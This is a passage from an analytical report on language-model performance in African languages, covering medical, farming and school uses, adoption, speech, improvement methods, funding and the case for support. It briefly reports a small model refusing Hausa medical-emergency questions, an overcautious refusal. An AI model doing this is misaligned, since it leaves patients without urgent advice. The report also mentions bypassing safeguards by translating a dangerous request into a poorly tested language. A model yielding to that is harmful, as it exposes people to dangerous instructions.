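| Less reliable safeguards | Mostly argued, because there are few tests |
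| Poor countries falling further behind | Only argued |

### Medical advice

*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models in 12 languages, four of them African, with all instructions written in the language of the test. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers on MedExpQA, one of the paper's six question sets, which has 125 multiple-choice exam questions for doctors. Each figure is the average of the first two of five runs.

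| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu | Yoruba | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 | 11 | 18 | 15 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 27 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 19 | 29 | 31 | 43 |
| gpt-oss-120B (open) | 13 | 23 | 25 | 26 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 27B (open) | 28 | 38 | 44 | 55 | 84 |
| MedGemma 4B (open, medical) | 35 | 59 | 68 | 76 | 82 |
| Qwen3 8B (open) | 29 | 81 | 91 | 79 | 91 |

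The first three models have the same error rate in English, but in Wolof two of them make about twice as many errors as Gemini, so a clinic in Senegal couldn't use an English test to choose between them. Qwen3 8B did worse than guessing in Zulu and Wolof, probably because it often didn't answer in a usable form. Because there were only 125 questions, most of these figures have a margin of error of six to nine points either way. GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum, so it may do better at a higher setting.

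Claude models translated the questions with the help of a medical dictionary that included no African language, so bad translations may have caused some errors. But Gemini answered 78% of the Wolof questions correctly, so most of them must have been clear enough to answer. Translation is unlikely to be the main reason GPT-5 missed 43%.

Exam questions are also unlike the questions that people ask at work. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,609 questions that 101 community health workers in Rwanda recorded in Kinyarwanda. Experts used a 1-to-5 scale to rate answers from five models and from local doctors and nurses on 11 criteria, such as whether an answer left out something important.

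Four of the five models scored an average of only 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English, and they still scored higher than the local clinicians. Gemini 2.0 Flash had outscored the clinicians by about 0.8 points in English. The fifth model, Meditron-70B, was built for medicine but produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda. Answers in Kinyarwanda needed more tokens and cost about a quarter more, but each still cost less than half a US cent.

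The true language gap could be larger or smaller than 0.15 points, because the experts rated 401 questions in English and a different 105 in Kinyarwanda. Nurses had also rejected about a fifth of the original recordings and linguists had corrected the transcripts, but a health worker speaking into a phone would not get this help. The raters also seemed to prefer the models' longer, more structured answers to the clinicians' brief ones.

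Where internet access is patchy, people may have to rely on small models that run on an ordinary computer. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Oladimeji, Olawuyi et al., 2026) tested five of these models on 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, in English and Hausa. Two Hausa speakers without medical training scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines. They gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a partial one, 0 for a wrong or unintelligible one, and −1 for a harmful one.

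The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. Raters initially marked 5% of the English answers and 38% of the Hausa answers as harmful. They often disagreed about harm, mainly over whether a garbled reply to an emergency should count. After the researchers set a rule for such cases, the Hausa figure was 25%.

MedGemma 4B returned nothing for most Hausa questions, Gemma 2 9B often refused to answer, and Llama 3.1 8B sometimes replied in Swahili. A patient is unlikely to act on a blank response or an answer in the wrong language. Fluent but wrong advice is more dangerous because a patient might follow it and, for example, stop taking tuberculosis drugs after two months of a six-month course.

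A much more capable Gemini model averaged 1.75 in Hausa, so Oladimeji and colleagues conclude that the problem is the class of model, not the language. That conclusion fits the Rwandan results, but their own evidence for it is limited. Many calls to the Gemini model failed, and the published averages imply that it answered only four questions in each language, all about tuberculosis. On those four questions the small models averaged about 0.05 in Hausa, so the difference was still large.

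### Farming and school

Many developing regions have more than 1,000 farmers for every agricultural adviser, according to *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026). The chatbot Farmer.Chat has handled over 1.5 million queries in four countries.

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes prototype services that mostly reason in English and use separate translation models to communicate with farmers. The extra steps slow replies and make the services more expensive to build and maintain. Performance is still poor in languages with very little data, and farmers often have local names for crops, pests and diseases that the software may not recognize. Kikuyu has no standard spelling to check a transcript against. A mistranslated name could lead a farmer to spray for the wrong pest, though this is an inference from the developers'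 difficulties, not a measured error rate.

Weak support may affect schoolwork more widely. Daepp and Slaughter analysed Copilot conversations from 2024 and found that schoolwork was the main use for most users in two-thirds of countries. It was also more common in poorer countries (rank correlation with income per person −0.64), perhaps because students there were the first to take up chatbots.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, made about three times as many errors in African languages as in English on IrokoBench's primary-school mathematics test, which is the closest evidence on how well models help with schoolwork. Newer models do better. Older pupils mostly study in English, French or Portuguese, so the loss is probably greatest for younger children and for parents who want to help them but don't know the school's language.

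### Do fewer people use AI?

*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compares AI use in 147 countries and economies, using Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI. It classifies each country by the amount of web text in its dominant language. In 2025 the share was 9.9% in countries where the dominant language is low-resource and 21.3% in the others.

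Misra and colleagues estimate that language accounts for 2.1 percentage points of that difference, or about a fifth, after allowing for income per person, electricity, internet access and the age of the population. If they are right, removing the language disadvantage would raise use in the low-resource group from 10.0% to 12.1%, an increase of 21% (95% confidence interval 4% to 38%).

The estimate is fragile. Misra and colleagues used four statistical methods, and two of them gave confidence intervals that barely include zero. They also did not control for literacy or schooling. People who read little are less likely to use a chatbot in any language, so some of the estimated effect of language may be due to poor schooling.

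The classification of countries is another weakness. Cameroon, Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo count as high-resource, presumably because of French, but Côte d'Ivoire, where French is the official language, counts as low-resource. Misra and colleagues report that other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger effects. Language probably has some effect on AI use, but the size of that effect is very uncertain. Misra and colleagues also warn that poor countries could fall further behind economically if they miss out on AI, but their data can't test this.

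### Extra work for users

People who do use AI may have to put in more effort to get a good answer. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, use the term in their title for the work that falls on users when a system doesn't fit their language, culture or circumstances. They surveyed 411 AI users online, 282 in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria, and asked what challenges or concerns they had with AI tools. They then sorted the answers of 385 respondents into four categories, which could overlap:

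| Category | Problems included | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | Misunderstanding the user's accent or language, lack of cultural awareness, bias, rudeness | 51.9% |
| Infrastructural | Slow answers, need for a stronger internet signal | 43.1% |
| Epistemic | Wrong answers, misinformation, missing sources or explanations | 33.8% |
| Interaction | Trouble writing prompts or being understood | 14.0% |

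Misunderstandings of accent or language affected 29.0% of respondents, compared with 51.9% for the first category. The survey did not separate people who spoke English with a Kenyan accent from people who wrote in Swahili, although the two groups face different problems.

Oyemike and colleagues asked people whether they check AI answers against other sources, which is one kind of extra work. About 85% said they did, including 91.5% of those who reported epistemic problems and 80.8% of the rest. Cultural and linguistic problems made no clear difference (86.0% among people who reported them and 82.7% among those who didn't), so the survey offers little evidence that people check more because a model handles their language badly. They may do other extra work, such as rephrasing a question several times, but the survey did not measure how much time or money that takes.

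All 385 respondents had at least one of the four kinds of problem, but this is partly a result of the method. The researchers asked only about problems and left out people who chose none of the relevant options. They also had no comparison group in, say, Britain, where many users would surely complain about wrong answers too.

The sample probably understates the problems the wider population faces. About 95% of respondents were under 35, and about 85% had education beyond secondary school. The survey was available only in English and French, which excluded people who read only Swahili or Hausa.

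### Speaking to a machine

Many people would find it easier to speak to a machine than to type. *South African Voice AI Stumbles on Local Accents, Latency and Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that voice AI in South Africa has problems with accents, delays and language coverage. Fewer than one in ten South Africans speak English at home, so a system that works only with the accents of native speakers will misunderstand many people even when they use English.

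Oyemike and colleagues cite AfriSpeech-200, a collection of more than 67,000 recordings from 13 African countries, as evidence that speech recognition systems still struggle with African-accented English unless developers adapt them to it. Someone who switches from Zulu to English can therefore avoid the model's weak Zulu when typing but still be misunderstood when speaking.

Results in African languages themselves are worse, and the transcripts from GPT-4o's audio version were mostly useless. A transcription error affects everything that follows, because a model can't give good advice about a symptom that was transcribed incorrectly. The number of people who give up on voice services because of these errors is unknown.

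### Less is known about safety

Companies train models to decline dangerous requests, respond carefully to people in distress and avoid demeaning groups. As Azime and colleagues point out, most safety research has focused on English. Some of the effect of safety training in English carries over to other languages, but a good test result in English doesn't show how reliably the same model behaves in Hausa or Oromo. The safeguards may work well in some African languages and badly in others, and most of these languages have had too little testing for anyone to know.

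A safeguard can also fail by being too strict. When Gemma 2 9B refused to answer questions in Hausa about medical emergencies, it did not tell a patient who needed urgent care to seek it.

Testing in more languages requires people who speak them well. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two closed models' answers in English and Swahili, using a language model to judge whether they were similar. A native speaker agreed with 95% of its judgements. In one case where they disagreed, the judge treated "they're still learning" as equivalent to *ni utoto tu*, "it is just childishness", but the native speaker found the Swahili harsher. An automated test can easily miss that kind of insult, and it would probably miss more in a language that the judge handles less well than Swahili.

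### When people can use another language

A benchmark gap overstates what many speakers lose, because they can use another language. GPT-5 got 27% of the medical exam questions wrong in Yoruba and 12% in English. A Yoruba speaker who is equally comfortable in English can avoid the higher error rate by asking in English, but one who knows only Yoruba can't.

In the Rwandan study, clinicians could choose a language for their answers. Doctors preferred English and nurses preferred Kinyarwanda, so good Kinyarwanda support probably matters more to nurses and community health workers than to doctors.

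The Copilot data suggest that many people already make this switch. Daepp and Slaughter also found that most languages in which models scored below 65% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning were used less than a hundredth as much as English. The five African languages on that test averaged 41.3%. Weak performance may therefore have discouraged people from using these languages with Copilot, though the data can't prove it.

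Using English also has a drawback that these tests don't measure. A patient may know the exact word for a kind of pain in Yoruba but only a vague one in English, and the model will then give a good answer to a less precise question. The medical tests also used one language at a time, so they don't show how well a model would understand a message from Nairobi that mixes English and Swahili.

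## What has been done to improve models in African languages, and how well has it worked?

Developers have tried four main approaches: collecting more text and speech, fine-tuning a general model on examples, continuing its pretraining on African text, and training a new model from scratch. Fine-tuning and continued pretraining have raised scores by 15 points or more on some tests. The resulting models do best on narrow tasks and often score lower than newer or larger general models on general questions.

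The table gives one example of each approach. The tests and languages differ, so the results don't rank the approaches.

| Approach | What it needs | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting text | People who know the languages, crawling, cleaning | AfirkaLLM | A corpus of 18.6 billion tokens |
| Fine-tuning | Hundreds or thousands of examples with answers | Llama 3 70B on clinical questions in 11 languages | From 40.6% to about 58% |
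| Continued pretraining | Billions of tokens and an open-weight model | Qwen3.5-4B on Swahili exam questions | From 35.4% to 50.3% |
| Training from scratch | Billions of tokens and a new token list | MzansiLM on Xhosa news topics | F1 of 78.5 after fine-tuning |

### Collecting text and speech

The other approaches all depend on having text. Data Science for Social Impact started with about 26.6 million documents for AfirkaLLM. It removed roughly 9 million that were too short to use and a million exact duplicates, which left 16.5 million. The team recorded the licence of every source and kept varieties of a language separate, such as a Nigerian and a Ghanaian variety that share a label. AfirkaLLM's contributors also helped Common Crawl find more African pages.

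Five languages account for two-thirds of the tokens, so the team adjusts how often each of its 40 chosen languages appears in training. The collection is less than 1% of what developers use to pretrain a general model. The first part of the team's account, from October 2026, covers the corpus and leaves the training results to the second part, so it is good evidence that more text exists but not of how much that text improves a model.

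Better language identification can recover text that crawlers have already collected. The mobile industry's trade body, GSMA, and the AI company Pleias released CommonLingua, a tool that identifies 334 languages, 61 of them African (GSMA, 2026). It has only 2 million parameters (weights) but outperforms systems up to 300 times as large. Its small size matters because it has to run on billions of pages.

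Much African text exists only on paper. In November 2026, Amini released Soma-1X Lite, an open-weight model that turns images of paper records into text (Amini, 2026). At about 15,000 pages an hour and $0.22 per 1,000 pages, it could process a million pages in less than three days for about $220 in computing. Scanning the pages and getting permission to use them would probably cost far more. In Amini's test on ten African languages, the model made fewer errors on average than four other open models, but that ranking doesn't show how many errors remain.

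Speech data is harder to collect because a speech recognition system usually needs recordings with matching transcripts, which few websites offer. CLEAR Global's *Lessons from Advancing African Language AI* credits recent progress to investments such as the Lacuna Fund, African Next Voices and Mozilla's Common Voice, where volunteers record sentences. This is plausible, but a list of projects doesn't show how much each one improved the models.

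### Fine-tuning on translated questions

Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of a task, such as questions with their correct answers. A few hundred examples can be enough to change the model's scores.

For *Bridging the Gap* (2025), Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues had people translate existing English tests into Amharic, Bambara, Igbo, Sepedi, Shona, Sesotho, Setswana and Tsonga, about a million words in all. The tests were Winogrande, in which a model works out which of two people or things a sentence refers to, and three medical sections of a knowledge test. Translation, corrections and quality checks cost about $40,200, or roughly four US cents per word. Experienced translators were hard to find for several languages. Reviewers corrected 65% of the Shona items in Winogrande, compared with 5% of the Sesotho ones.

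The researchers then trained more than 400 versions of Llama 3 70B, in these eight languages and in Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu. The table shows the average gain in percentage points when they trained and tested a model in the same language:

| Training questions | Clinical knowledge | Reading comprehension | Virology | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College medicine | 17.4 | 9.4 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
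| Winogrande | 1.2 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

These eight gains average 5.6 points, but clinical knowledge accounts for almost two-fifths of the total. That gain came from training on about 200 questions in college medicine, a closely related subject. Even with that gain, Llama reached only about 58%, while GPT-4o scored 70.6% without fine-tuning.

Two hundred questions are far too few to teach a model Tsonga, so they probably mainly helped Llama use what it had already learned, for example by training it to answer multiple-choice questions in the language. That would explain why training on medicine also helped with reading comprehension. Training in one African language raised scores in the others by an average of 2.9 points, while doubling the number of questions from 33 to 66 added only 2.3.

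The choice of questions mattered more than the number. Alhanai and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well each question would prepare a model for a particular test. In the medical experiment, models trained on the top-rated third of questions scored 5.4 points higher on average than those trained on the bottom third. Because the ratings measure how well a question suits one test, they provide little evidence about whether good translations work better than bad ones.

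Translated questions can also sound odd in their new language. One Winogrande item depends on whether a woman who dislikes the song "Sandstorm" would buy a ticket to a jazz concert. For about a fifth of the items, the translation was understandable, but at least one of two reviewers did not consider the sentence typical. GPT-4o scored about three points higher on the typical items. The researchers did not test whether training on locally written questions works better than training on translated ones.

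Fine-tuning can also make a very small model useful for one language. Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap* describes a model that runs on the user's own device, so each answer costs almost nothing. The model beat Gemma 3 4B on translation, measured by BLEU and chrF++, and reached 94% of the performance of Gemma 3 27B, which is 27 times as large. These scores don't measure how good its advice in Swahili would be.

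### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining trains an existing model further on text prediction, mostly with text in the chosen languages. It can teach vocabulary and grammar that a few hundred questions can't, but it usually takes billions of tokens. A model can also lose skills it learned from English, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers try to prevent this by including English text in the new training data.

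Lugha-Llama, a 2025 model from Princeton, is Llama 3.1 8B trained on another 10 billion tokens. In two of its three versions, 40% of the text was in English, drawn from educational web pages in one and mathematical documents in the other. *Lugha-Llama* reports gains of up to eight points over Llama 3.1 8B on the IrokoBench knowledge test.

Developers also have to decide how much of the training each language gets. Princeton's *Lugha-Llama* describes a method called UniMax, which gives languages equal shares unless that would repeat a language's text too many times. Lugha-Llama's limit was four passes through the same text.

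Yu and colleagues used UniMax for AfriqueLLM, a set of models trained on about 26 billion tokens. They had 2.9 billion tokens of Swahili and 318 million of Igbo, but used about 1.07 billion of each, so the models went through the Igbo text more than three times. Repetition gives Igbo more weight in training, but it can't add words or subjects missing from the text.

Cohere Labs' *NILEAGI-SUB* gives scores for a later model in the series before and after further training on African languages. On 2,569 Swahili exam questions, the general model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 35.4%, and the adapted model, AfriqueQwen3.5-4B, scored 50.3%. Cohere Labs warns against crediting the whole gain to the extra training, because the two models received different prompts. The general model was told in Swahili to reply with one letter, while the adapted model got a short text ending in *Jibu:*, Swahili for "Answer:".

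### Training from scratch

A team that trains a model from scratch can choose the text and build a token list that suits its languages. But the model has to learn everything, even facts and arithmetic, from the text the team can find.

In *MzansiText and MzansiLM*, Lombard, Mawere and colleagues (2026) trained a model on all 11 official written languages of South Africa. MzansiLM has 125 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 70B has 560 times as many. Training took about 27 hours on four A100 chips, which are common in AI training.

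The corpus has 3.8 billion tokens, but 84% of them are in Afrikaans or English, and Ndebele has fewer than a million. A model trained with Afrikaans and English limited to a quarter each did worse, perhaps because it had much less text overall.

These are its results in Xhosa:

| Task | MzansiLM before fine-tuning | MzansiLM after fine-tuning | Llama 70B without fine-tuning | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
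| Sorting news by topic (F1) | 39.1 | 78.5 | 68.4 | 97.3 |
| Finding names in a text (F1) | 0.0 | 48.4 | 8.2 | 89.9 |
| Turning data into sentences (BLEU) | 0.0 | 20.65 | Not tested | 16.8 |
| Reading comprehension (% correct) | 27.8 | 21.9 | 41.3 | 65.9 |

Fine-tuning used examples of the same task for the first three tasks and a mixture of other tasks for reading comprehension. It didn't help on reading comprehension, where guessing would get 25% of answers right.

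MzansiLM, a model built at a university, beat the far larger Llama at sorting Xhosa news. However, Llama was given no training examples for this task, so the result is better evidence for the value of labelled data than for training a model from scratch. AfriBERTa, an older kind of model that can analyse text but not write it, is about the same size as MzansiLM and scored 87.0 at sorting news and 85.0 at identifying names. Someone who only needs to sort messages is probably better off with a model of that kind.

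MzansiLM also worked poorly as an all-purpose assistant. When Lombard and colleagues fine-tuned one version on all the tasks together, it scored 50.9 on the news task and zero on turning data into sentences.

MORENA, from the South African company Vambo AI, is 12 times as large as MzansiLM, with 1.5 billion parameters. It covers Afrikaans, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Ndebele, Nigerian Pidgin, Setswana, Shona, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu, as well as English and French. In September 2026 Udinmwen (2026), in *A homegrown African AI model is beating bigger rivals*, reported that it had outdone much larger systems. The test measured how well each model predicts text:

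bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / number of bytes in the text

*非洲本土AI模型MORENA問世 擊敗科技巨頭展現成本效益* (葉, 2026) reports that MORENA scored 1.408 bits per byte, better than the 25 other models in the test. A lower score means that the model gave real text a higher probability. At 1.408, a program could use the model's predictions to compress 1,000 bytes of text to about 176. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens allows a comparison between models with different token lists.

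Training the model took about 22,000 A100 GPU-hours and cost about $40,000. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model needs about 11 times as much computing to process the same text, because it is eight times as large and splits the text into 1.39 times as many tokens. Vambo AI also offers smaller versions and one that works offline on a laptop, which could help where internet access is poor.

The advantage in tokens may be smaller against other tokenizers. In Somide's ranking of 11 tokenizers, Gemma 4 came first for African languages overall. But for African languages written in the Latin alphabet, including all 12 of MORENA's, one of OpenAI's tokenizers and the older BLOOM added fewer extra tokens relative to English than Gemma 4 did.

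A good bits-per-byte score doesn't show that a model answers questions correctly. allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026) notes that the company recommends fine-tuning MORENA before use. It also quotes co-founder Isheanesu Misi's claim that MORENA is over three times the size of the second-largest African language model. This claim is doubtful because Hugging Face's *Aura-1B* page describes a model with 1.0 billion parameters trained from scratch for 21 African languages. Misi may be counting only models built in Africa.

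### Why a dedicated model can lose to a general one

Lugha-Llama 8B averaged 21.0 in African languages on AfroBench-Lite, while Gemma 2 9B, a general model of similar size, averaged 39.6. To judge the effect of the African text, we have to compare Lugha-Llama with Llama 3.1 8B, the model it was built from. Lugha-Llama did better than that model on the IrokoBench knowledge test.

The starting model is probably part of the explanation. On IrokoBench, Gemma 2 27B outscored even the much larger Llama 3.1 70B in African languages. A gain of up to eight points may not have been enough to match Gemma.

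Another likely reason is that Lugha-Llama's extra training taught it to continue text, not to follow instructions. If a prompt asks for a letter from A to D, such a model may instead write a second question or a long explanation. The scoring program then finds no valid answer and marks the response wrong, even if the model would have given the right option the highest probability.

Other tests support this explanation. Cohere Labs found that the Afrique models handle chat-style prompts badly, and counted missing or messy answers as wrong. MzansiLM scored zero at finding names before fine-tuning and 48.4 afterwards, though fine-tuning also taught it the task. A fairer comparison would give Lugha-Llama and Gemma the same instruction training, or check which option each model gives the highest probability instead of reading its reply.

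Answer format can't explain every case where a general model outscored one adapted to African languages. Even when Cohere Labs gave AfriqueQwen3.5-4B a prompt that suited it, the model scored 50.3%, while the general model Gemma 4 E4B scored 54.8%. The test had over 2,500 questions, so that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

General models also improve quickly. Gemma 3 27B scored about nine points higher in African languages than Gemma 2 27B, slightly more than Lugha-Llama's largest reported gain over its starting model. A team that adapts a model may therefore have to repeat the work every year or so to stay ahead. A good corpus stays useful for longer because developers can reuse it for the next model.

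The same caution applies to MORENA's results. It predicted text better than Lugha-Llama in eight of 12 languages, and 葉 reports that its instruction-trained version also did better in the five languages the two share. But beating Lugha-Llama shows little if Gemma 2 9B already scored almost twice as high. Comparing MORENA with Gemma 4 on answering questions would be more useful to someone choosing a model.

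Alhanai and colleagues found that machine-translated questions did not always lead to clearly different scores. They conclude that, for some uses, translation may make a model that works directly in the African language unnecessary.

### Who pays, and for what

The Gates Foundation has supported several of these projects. It paid all the research costs of the study by Alhanai and colleagues, two of whom worked at the foundation, and funded CLEAR Global's work on speech data and benchmarks from 2024 to 2026. In June, Whitehead (2026) reported in *World Bank and Gates Foundation Launch Initiative to Bring Chichewa Into AI* that the foundation also supports a World Bank initiative in Malawi, where Chichewa is the most widely spoken language.

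A larger programme, LINGUA Africa, has selected 26 projects connected to health, farming and justice. According to Whitehead (2026), in *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages*, they cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages with over 500 million speakers, though not all of these speakers will necessarily use what the projects build. The programme selected the projects in August 2026, so it's too early to judge its results.

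Some of the money comes from Africa. South Africa's National Research Foundation helped pay for MzansiLM, partly through a programme with the telecoms company Telkom, and the University of Cape Town provided the computers. MzansiLM used about 108 A100 hours, which would cost about $200 at MORENA's hourly rate, so salaries and data must have cost far more than computing.

Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, has contributed mainly through datasets. Its projects produced both the Xhosa tests on news topics and names and the labelled examples that made fine-tuning possible. CLEAR Global lists the recently launched Masakhane AI Hub among the efforts now supporting the field.

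Large AI companies have contributed mostly by releasing models for others to adapt. Lugha-Llama is adapted from Meta's Llama, Swahili Gemma from Google's Gemma, and AfriqueQwen from Alibaba's Qwen. Meta also developed NLLB and Seamless, two translation systems that CLEAR Global cites for covering a growing number of African languages. Researchers from Microsoft's AI for Good Lab worked on AfriqueLLM. African developers who rely on this help depend on the companies' decisions, since a company can keep its next model closed.

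### Who owns the data, and who profits?

Anyone can build on open data, including companies that share none of their income with the people who supplied it. Alhanai and colleagues paid the freelancers who worked on Winogrande more than the average South African wage, then released the translations under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use without further payment. AfirkaLLM's volunteers helped to expand Common Crawl, which any AI company can use. If a company uses this data to sell a better Setswana assistant, Setswana speakers may gain as customers, but the volunteers have no claim to the profits.

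Tech Labari's *Pleias and the GSMA Release Open Source Language Platform* argues that private data collections have shut out researchers who work on African languages. Pleias trained CommonLingua only on openly licensed and public domain text, including Wikipedia and news from Voice of America. A university in Kampala can use such text as freely as Google can, though Google has far more computing power to make use of it.

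Another option is to keep data under local control. Amini designed Soma to run on an institution's own computers, so that records never leave the country. This suits land registries and other records with personal details. It doesn't settle who should decide how a recorded folk tale is used, since the tale may belong to a community with no legal body to sign a licence.

A licence could also make a dataset free for African researchers but charge large companies, which would bring some money back to speakers. AfirkaLLM records each source's licence, which developers would need to know to respect such terms. But companies might leave out a language if its data cost too much. Hausa's many speakers could probably negotiate a better deal than speakers of Ekpeye, a language the best models can barely handle.

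## How strong is the case for supporting African languages, and which should come first?

The case for more support is strongest for languages that have millions of speakers, that models still handle badly, and whose speakers often can't fall back on English or French. Wolof is a good example. The case is weaker for written Swahili, which the best models already handle well, and for the smallest languages it rests mainly on equal treatment and heritage. Advocates use five arguments, which favour different languages:

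| Argument | Does the number of speakers matter? | Languages it favours |
|---|---|---|
| More people served | Yes | Large languages in which models do badly |
| Equal access to public services | Not in principle, but budgets limit how many languages a service can offer | Languages whose speakers can't use the official language |
| Economic return | Yes, together with speakers' income | Large languages in richer countries |
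| Safety | Partly | Languages in which people use AI but nobody has tested the safeguards |
| Survival of languages | Having few speakers strengthens the argument | Endangered languages |

### The arguments for support

Masakhane's plans emphasize the number of people who could benefit. Its African Languages Hub aims to give one billion Africans useful AI tools by 2029, and especially to reach women, older people, rural communities and those who mainly speak their first language. A billion is about two-thirds of the continent's population, and supporting a few dozen languages could reach most of those people. But counting speakers overstates the benefit, because many of them would use English or French anyway.

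In *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI*, the Hub's director, Chenai Chair (2026), argues that supporting African languages is a matter of equal treatment. If an AI health assistant gives reliable advice in English but worse advice in Shona, patients at the same clinic get different standards of care. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* makes a similar case for schools, public services and banking. This argument covers every language, since a patient who speaks only Tjwao, a very small Zimbabwean language, needs good advice as much as one who speaks Hausa, but no government can run services in 2,000 languages. The argument is most convincing when AI replaces a service people already had. A clinic that replaces a Shona-speaking nurse with a chatbot that works well only in English makes its service worse for Shona speakers.

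Economic arguments for supporting African languages often include a large number. Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025) cites research suggesting that AI could add up to $100 billion a year to African economies. That is an upper estimate for AI in general, and much of the gain could come from office work that people already do in English or French, so it is little help in estimating the return on supporting a language such as Ewe.

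Some governments still see an economic interest. Togo has asked its citizens to contribute texts, recordings and translations for AI models, and Barker (2026), in *Africa’s AI challenge*, quotes a forum that links this effort to both "cultural sovereignty and economic relevance". A company seeking profit would tend to choose languages with richer speakers. That may justify public money for the other languages, but it doesn't show that the money would earn a return.

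Safety is one reason to support African languages. Azime and colleagues point out that developers often make or test safeguards in a new language by machine-translating English material. If the translation is poor, the test can miss failures, so problems are most likely to go unnoticed in the languages that models translate worst. Weak safeguards can harm a language's speakers, and they can also harm everyone else, because someone who wants dangerous instructions can translate the request into that language. The risk of this misuse doesn't depend on how many people speak the language, but the model must be able to give a useful answer, so the risk is probably greater in Hausa than in Ekpeye.

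Arguments about language survival favour the languages with the fewest speakers. Chukura (2026), in *African cultures and languages deserve to be digitised*, reports that almost a third of Africa's languages are endangered and that a tenth may disappear within a century. Chukura also asked Claude for the history of the Shilluk, Chukura's own people in South Sudan, and got a few short, simplified paragraphs. This shows a gap in Claude's knowledge of the Shilluk more than in its ability to use their language. Recordings of oral history would help fill that gap even if no model ever learned to write Shilluk.

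It's also unclear how much AI can do to keep a language alive. A language dies when parents stop passing it on to their children, and a chatbot can't pass it on for them. But keyboards, dictionaries and recordings can help people who want to keep using it. Occhini and colleagues also make an argument based on rights. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises a right to revitalise, use, develop and pass on a language, however few people speak it. But the declaration is not a binding treaty and doesn't settle who should pay.

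### Many users already work in English or French

This objection is largely true of the people who use AI today. In the Copilot conversations that Daepp and Slaughter studied, Africans used English more than you would expect from estimates of how many speak it. But models handled African languages badly at the time, so the users' choice doesn't show which language they would prefer. Daepp and Slaughter also cite earlier research on the internet in Egypt, where a lack of content in people's main language limited what they could usefully do online even with access.

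The objection also overlooks people who don't read or write. A model that writes better Twi would do little for someone who can't read it. González Senosiain (2026), in *The AI That Still Does Not Know How to Listen*, reports that a speaker at a September 2026 summit in Accra called language technology in Ghana a voice problem, not a text problem.

Recent projects have put much of their effort into speech. African Next Voices collected 9,000 hours of conversation in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, according to Semafor, an average of 500 hours per language. Masakhane's Hub wants to collect 500 hours in each of 50 languages. Chair expects that amount to be enough to fine-tune a speech recognition model to about ten errors per 100 words. The open models that Tonja and colleagues tested made at least 85 errors per 100 words. A project in Senegal, one of the 26 that LINGUA Africa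 selected, is collecting Wolof and Pulaar speech and text specifically for people who never went to school.

Because some users are educated, it makes sense to choose languages by how many speakers have no good alternative, which can be far fewer than the total number of speakers. But Misra and colleagues note that reliable figures on second-language speakers are often missing.

### Translation into English is enough

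Translating questions into English helped the weaker models on IrokoBench, but it lowered GPT-4o's average, and the translation program was weak in some of the languages where it was most needed. These results suggest that developers can't yet rely on one good model and a separate program that translates every question into English and every answer back.

Massoud and Ahmadi provide evidence that translation doesn't get around the shortage of text. They used data on six kinds of resource to predict how well systems perform in different languages, with weights scaled to add up to about ten. For machine translation, coverage in large text collections got a weight of 3.0, benchmarks 2.8, existing models 1.9 and parallel text 1.8, while grammars and dictionaries together got only 0.4. These weights show correlation, not cause, and a resource can get a low weight merely because it overlaps with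 the others. Still, they suggest that a language with a grammar and a dictionary but little text is unlikely to have good machine translation.

Translation can still be worth funding. A survey of 861 people in Indonesia, *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (2025), found high demand for search and machine translation among speakers of 70 languages. Like many African countries, Indonesia has hundreds of local languages and a shared national one, but Africans might answer differently. Building a good translator for Ewe requires Ewe text, and a speech translator also requires Ewe recordings, so the work would itself support the language.

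### General progress will close the gap

Good evidence supports this objection for some languages. In early 2026, the best closed models answered everyday questions in about a dozen African languages almost as well as in European ones. Companies don't disclose how much of that improvement came from deliberate work on those languages. A donor who pays for additional ordinary web text in Swahili may be buying data that AI companies would have collected anyway. The objection is much weaker for speech, for open models and for the least supported languages, such as Ekpeye.

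Use of AI has not caught up in the same way. Misra and colleagues compared the share of working-age people who used AI in two groups of countries:

| Dominant language | 2024 | 2025 | Relative growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | 8.5% | 9.9% | 17% |
| Other | 17.2% | 21.3% | 23% |

Misra and colleagues estimate that language accounted for 1.2 percentage points of the difference in 2024 and 2.1 in 2025. A direct test of the change gave only 0.08 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.21 to 2.00, so the language effect could have shrunk or grown. People may also take longer than a year to notice that a model has improved. They also conclude that building high-quality datasets is "the only solution", which is too strong. More data would help, but the best models have already become good in several languages with little public text.

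Occhini and colleagues argue that the gap is widening because English gains far more new models each year than any other language. They call English over-resourced because another English model adds little, while the same effort could create something new in an unserved language. That is a good reason to redirect some work, but counts of models can exaggerate the trend. If English went from 10,000 models to 20,000 and Igbo from 10 to 20, the difference between them would double even though both grew at the same rate.

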